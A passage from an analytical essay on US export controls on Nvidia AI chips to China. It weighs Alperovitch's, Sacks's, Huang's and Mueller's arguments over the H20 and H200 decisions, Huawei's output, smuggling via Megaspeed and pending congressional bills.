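Their second argument was that each H20 made for China uses up capacity that could have produced a chip for an American buyer. The H20 uses many of the same components and packaging plants as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American companies were struggling to get. Alperovitch made a similar point in December, when he said US government agencies had told him they couldn't get enough chips for inference. This is a strong argument against making more H20s, but a much weaker one against selling those that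 already existed. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was for H20 stock and purchase commitments left over from the ban, and selling finished chips from that stock would have taken nothing away from American customers.

The letter's signatories also predicted that the Chinese military would use H20s, and the AI models running on them, for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They gave no example of the military using the chip, relying instead on Beijing's policy of adapting civilian technology for military use and on a State Department statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. Alperovitch adds in his testimony that Chinese law can compel any company to cooperate with the military. This evidence makes military use likely, but it doesn't show how much the H20 would help a military that could also use other chips.

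Finally, the signatories warned that giving way on the H20 would encourage China to ask for more. The Free Press (2025) reported that Nvidia's Huang had already said, on a visit to Beijing in mid-July, that he hoped to sell China better chips than the H20. Five months later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. As the headline suggests, he opposed selling China the latest chips, but he thought an old chip could win customers from Huawei at little risk. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025).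 Fortune (2025) reports that Huang has long argued that controls shut American companies out of the market and encourage Chinese ones to develop alternatives.

Sacks was right that the H20 was old by American standards, since Nvidia was already selling the next generation. But memory has improved much more slowly than processors, and Somala estimates that a chip one generation old can still deliver 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one. An inference chip therefore stays useful for longer than a training chip.

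The argument about Huawei depends on whether an H20 sale replaces the sale of a Huawei chip. In 2025, it often wouldn't have. Somala reported that Huawei planned to make about 400,000 Ascend chips that year, only 100,000 of them 910Cs. Nvidia's Chinese customers had ordered more than three times as many H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for around a million 910Cs, after which it might have to use older technology. If Huawei could sell everything it made, H20s would add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei.

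The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period. Once Huawei can make enough chips, every Nvidia sale could reduce its revenue and leave it with fewer developers writing software for its hardware. Sales in 2025 might have delayed Huawei's growth, but they would also have given China more computing power in the meantime. The best case for selling therefore rests on the assumption that holding Huawei back later matters more than holding Chinese AI companies back now. Alperovitch rejects this argument because he expects Beijing to keep funding Huawei whatever Nvidia sells.

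Nvidia said on X that the H20 controls "didn't slow China" and had only held back American leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. But the ban had been too short for anyone to show by July whether it was working. Chinese companies still had about a million H20s, and Somala estimates that controls on AI hardware usually take one to two years to have their full effect.

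### Beijing discourages the purchases

The Chinese government did not welcome the chips. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for chips that could reveal their location. Two weeks earlier, Alperovitch had proposed a way to do this. He says it would need no satellite receiver or communications equipment inside the chip, and that the bill would not create a kill switch. Still, the calls for location tracking, which was meant to catch smugglers, had given Beijing a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell.

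By mid-August Beijing was reportedly warning companies off the H20. Later that month The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales for the latest quarter were about $50 million, compared with the $16 billion ordered in the spring.

This weakened the case for selling the chips more than the case against it. Even if Washington let Nvidia compete with Huawei, Beijing could keep Nvidia from winning. Rhodium Group points out that the Trump administration wanted China to depend on American technology while China was trying to end that dependence. Lutnick can't have helped by talking about addiction, since he was describing what Chinese officials were trying to avoid. Supporters of sales could plausibly answer that China learned from the April ban not to rely on Nvidia, but it had already been pursuing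 self-sufficiency in chips for a decade.

Opponents of sales also had to explain why Beijing would turn the H20 away if it was as critical to China as the July letter claimed. After China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips in September, *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took the decision as a sign that Chinese chipmaking had advanced far enough to do without American designs. The Daily Star commentary *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* had been more sceptical in August, judging that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still had a long way to go to catch up with Nvidia and that China had little choice for the time being.

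The spring orders support the sceptical view. Companies building and running AI models wanted H20s in enormous numbers, but officials were willing to make them go without in order to develop a domestic chip industry. Beijing's discouragement is therefore better evidence of its priorities than of Huawei's quality. It supports Alperovitch's prediction that China will back Huawei regardless of what Nvidia sells. But it weakens his hope of using China's dependence on American chips to deter an invasion of Taiwan, because a threat to cut off the H20 would do little to deter a government that is already telling its companies not to buy it.

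## The H200 decision of December 2025 and his call for a complete ban

One Monday in December 2025, a federal prosecutor in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into smugglers who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100s and H200s to China. That afternoon, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China. Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" in an emergency episode of ChinaTalk, recorded with its host, Jordan Schneider.

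Allowing sales of the H200 was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score under the export rules is 989 × 16 = 15,824. That is more than three times the old ceiling of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. Unlike the H20, the H200 is a strong training chip.

### His objections

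Alperovitch's main concern was military. The administration's own AI plan called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, and he couldn't see why the administration would help China do the same. He asked whether the United States would sell China aircraft carriers next. He also compared the decision to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which he said might have helped Soviet farmers but could also have helped test nuclear weapons. This comparison fits better than the one with aircraft carriers because AI chips also have civilian uses.

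Chinese companies were already training models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Singapore, so Schneider asked what they would gain from having the chips in China. Alperovitch answered that Chinese agencies can't put classified data on a public cloud in Malaysia, but can take over chips that private companies hold in China. This is his best reason for thinking direct sales are worse than overseas rental.

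According to Schneider, Huang argued that the Chinese military would get the chips it needed anyway and was too sophisticated to rely on American technology for sensitive work. Later reports support the first claim better than the second. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported purchases by institutions under US restrictions. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, cited a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military had bought servers from the American company Super Micro. He didn't describe what the universities did with the servers.

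Alperovitch also objected that American buyers were short of chips. This argument is stronger for the H200 than it was for leftover H20s, because Nvidia doesn't make a special Chinese version of the H200, so an American company could use any that went to China. He wanted to "kneecap" Chinese competitors in civilian industries as well, including cars and energy, which someone could oppose while still accepting his military argument.

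He complained that the United States bans the export of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China but was now exporting it inside the H200. This contradiction already existed with the H20, which had benefited from the 2024 rule's exemption for packaged memory. Huawei gets no memory for its own chips this way, but its customers get fast AI chips with fast memory, which is much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

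He said the United States had got nothing from China in return. According to him, Beijing hadn't asked for the H200, and the subject hadn't come up when Trump met Xi Jinping. He saw the decision as a favour to Huang, who seemed to be calling the president almost daily.

Alperovitch thought Huang would next seek permission to sell Blackwell chips and then their successor, Rubin. He had also heard that some officials wanted to relax controls on chipmaking machines. Chinese companies lacked only computing power, he said, and it "will now flow into China". He expected these companies to catch up with American models and cause a second, worse DeepSeek shock.

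### Can Chinese companies leave Nvidia?

Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite parts of its software and tune it again. If Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to attract developers.

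Alperovitch called this ridiculous because "chips aren't cocaine". He pointed out that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all moving to their own chips, and that Google and Anthropic had reportedly trained Gemini and Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips. He said American companies had switched in months, and that Chinese companies would switch to Huawei in "days or weeks" once its chips were good enough, since AI could rewrite the code.

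The American examples show that companies can leave CUDA, but not that they can do it in weeks. Google has been developing its own chips and the software for them since the mid-2010s. DeepSeek now serves customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026. AI has become much better at programming since Alperovitch made the claim, so switching is probably getting easier, though better software can't fix an unreliable or slow chip.

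He also joked that, by Huang's logic, Nvidia should give CUDA to its rival AMD in case AMD invents something better. The joke shows an inconsistency in Huang's position, but it also weakens Alperovitch's own argument, because Nvidia protects CUDA for its help in keeping customers, an effect Alperovitch says barely exists.

If switching is as easy as Alperovitch says, selling chips gives Washington no lasting hold over Chinese companies. That undermines both Huang's argument and Alperovitch's earlier hope of keeping China dependent on American chips. It also means a ban hurts Chinese companies only as long as Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

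### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei can't currently come close to matching American chip production. Feith cites 2026 estimates from the Institute for Progress, measured in equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The institute puts American production at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American figure. Feith and the institute both favour controls, but their conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because Huawei would still produce less than a tenth of the American total if it made four times the highest figure.

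Huawei's chips are also weaker. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

An H200 has roughly two-fifths of a B300's processing power, so about 400,000 H200s would equal the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Large sales would therefore have greatly increased China's supply, whatever software its companies used.

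### The argument that controls build the rival they fear

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks the whole policy is a mistake. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he writes that Beijing wants China to make its own chips and set up a $47 billion fund for this in May 2024. It also discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which they would otherwise be willing to buy. In his view, by cutting these companies off from the best American chips, Washington pushes them towards domestic suppliers, as Beijing wants.

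Mueller also rejects the premises behind the controls. He argues that AI is an information technology with mostly civilian uses, and that developing it is not a race with a finish line, just as developing computers and networks was not. In his view, American companies lead because they sell to the world and can invest the proceeds. He compares chip controls with US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s, which the government abandoned under pressure from business and civil society. He thinks that controlling computing power will require restrictions on more and more of the digital economy, and that some of the companies asking for restrictions want protection from competitors.

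Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls to provoke it, so it would pursue its own chips anyway. Alperovitch says the same about Huawei. This is persuasive about Beijing's intentions, but less so about Chinese companies, which ordered H20s in enormous numbers when they could. Mueller is probably right that controls make those companies more willing to help Huawei improve. For now, though, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the demand it already has. Extra demand will help it more once it can expand production, so the argument depends heavily on controls on chipmaking machines.

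The encryption comparison is weaker because anyone can copy encryption software at almost no cost, while advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on a few equipment suppliers.

The deepest disagreement is about whether a lead in AI lasts. In his congressional testimony, Alperovitch predicted that AI systems would begin to speed up their own improvement significantly, giving the first country to reach that point an advantage its rival might never overcome. If he is right, even delaying China by several months could justify heavy commercial losses. Mueller's objection about those losses is much stronger if AI spreads as earlier computing technologies did.

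### What he asked Congress to do

Alperovitch set out his full programme on 16 April 2026, before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He mainly demanded that the government grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China, "period". Most of his other proposals dealt with ways China could get computing power without a licence.

Alperovitch wanted more civil penalties for companies that break the rules. A criminal case is slow and requires a high standard of proof, whereas in a civil case the government could more easily fine a company, revoke its export privileges or remove it from procurement programmes. He also wanted cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, so that Chinese developers couldn't train models on chips abroad. He cited ByteDance's plan to assemble Blackwell chips in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company.

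He asked for controls on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Huawei had surprised Washington by producing fairly advanced chips with these machines, although the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had shown in 2019 that it was possible. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025. American sales grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion, but the American share fell from 23% to 9%. The United States can't do much about the other 91% without Japan and the Netherlands, so he proposed using American rules on foreign-made products if it couldn't persuade them.

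Alperovitch also warned that China could retaliate by withholding older, simpler chips, which many products need. He proposed tariffs on products containing Chinese chips to stop China from dominating that market.

Congress has taken up several of these ideas. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected two of the bills Alperovitch has discussed to pass by the end of the year.

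| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of buyers in China and other countries of concern | Alperovitch said in December 2025 that Huang had killed it, but that Congress might revive it |
| AI Overwatch Act | Make the Commerce Department notify Congress before licensing advanced chips, and restrict Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months | Likely to pass by the end of 2026, according to McGuire |
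| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to add ways of detecting diversion, such as location checks | The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it by April 2026, and it was before the Senate in June |
| MATCH Act | Align allied controls on chipmaking machines, and ban exports to China of the most advanced DUV machines made by the Dutch company ASML | Likely to pass by the end of 2026, according to McGuire |

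Alperovitch told the committee that AI Overwatch was a "sound framework". This is a little odd, because he had demanded no licences at all, and under AI Overwatch officials could still approve sales after notifying Congress. The MATCH Act is closer to what he wanted.

### Few H200s, many other chips

H200s have not reached China in large numbers. The Commerce Department attached fairly restrictive conditions to the licences, and China had received none of the chips by April 2026, according to Feith. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. That is equivalent to a tenth of Huawei's output at the top of the estimated range.

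Alperovitch correctly said in the December interview that Beijing would restrict H200 imports to protect demand for Huawei's chips, but this didn't fit well with his forecast that computing power would now pour into China. The administration hasn't started selling Blackwells to China, as he feared it would, and Congress is close to tightening the controls on chipmaking machines that he thought officials might relax. As for the second DeepSeek shock, the government's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro still put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

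Feith cites an independent analysis estimating that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. Even the low estimate is about seven times the number of licensed H200s.

Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because when a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia first, Taiwan records the destination as Malaysia, while China records the origin as Taiwan. The figures also include ordinary servers, but shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far more typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues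 estimate from their own data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, it seems to have mistakenly suspended the restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as well, because the Biden administration had made that restriction part of the rule. Feith says those subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwells for months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

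So refusing every H200 licence would have kept only a small part of this computing power from China. Alperovitch's proposals on smuggling and cloud customers address a much larger part of it.

### Megaspeed

The best-known overseas supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. It later said it had identified "substantially" all the rest after visiting more warehouses. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

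McGuire describes earlier warning signs about Megaspeed. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, the company's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers or experience of running data centres. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

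The affair became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive but returned after 11 days. On 9 November Alperovitch wrote on X that Megaspeed was "very clearly a Chinese shell company" that had illicitly sent Chinese AI developers billions of dollars of computing power, "almost certainly" with Huang's full awareness and support.

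The case bears out Alperovitch's warning of April 2025 that banned chips were reaching China through Singapore and Malaysia, but his post goes further than the evidence. Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal as long as the owner and its parent company weren't based in China, so a lot depends on who really controlled Megaspeed. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traced corporate links to past Chinese state investment. These links make Alperovitch's description of the company more plausible, but they don't show what Huang knew.

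### The November rule and Huang's testimony

On 16 November the administration issued a rule requiring licences to export AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they couldn't legally buy. This went beyond the identity checks Alperovitch had requested in April. Shilov (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the Commerce Department soon put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist.

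In quick response to the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Some critics thought the government was overreacting. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Washington had chosen to allow the Malaysian data centres, and for good reasons. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, prefers targeted enforcement, warning that sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. That worry is reasonable for licences covering whole countries, which also delay legitimate customers. But targeted enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are,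 and the Megaspeed case shows that even Nvidia can find this hard.

Huang had long insisted that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to McGuire, senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang gave no clear answer. Huang said he hadn't known at the time that the company was diverting chips to China. His admission supports what Alperovitch had said about smuggling, but the accusation that Huang knew and approved remains unproven.
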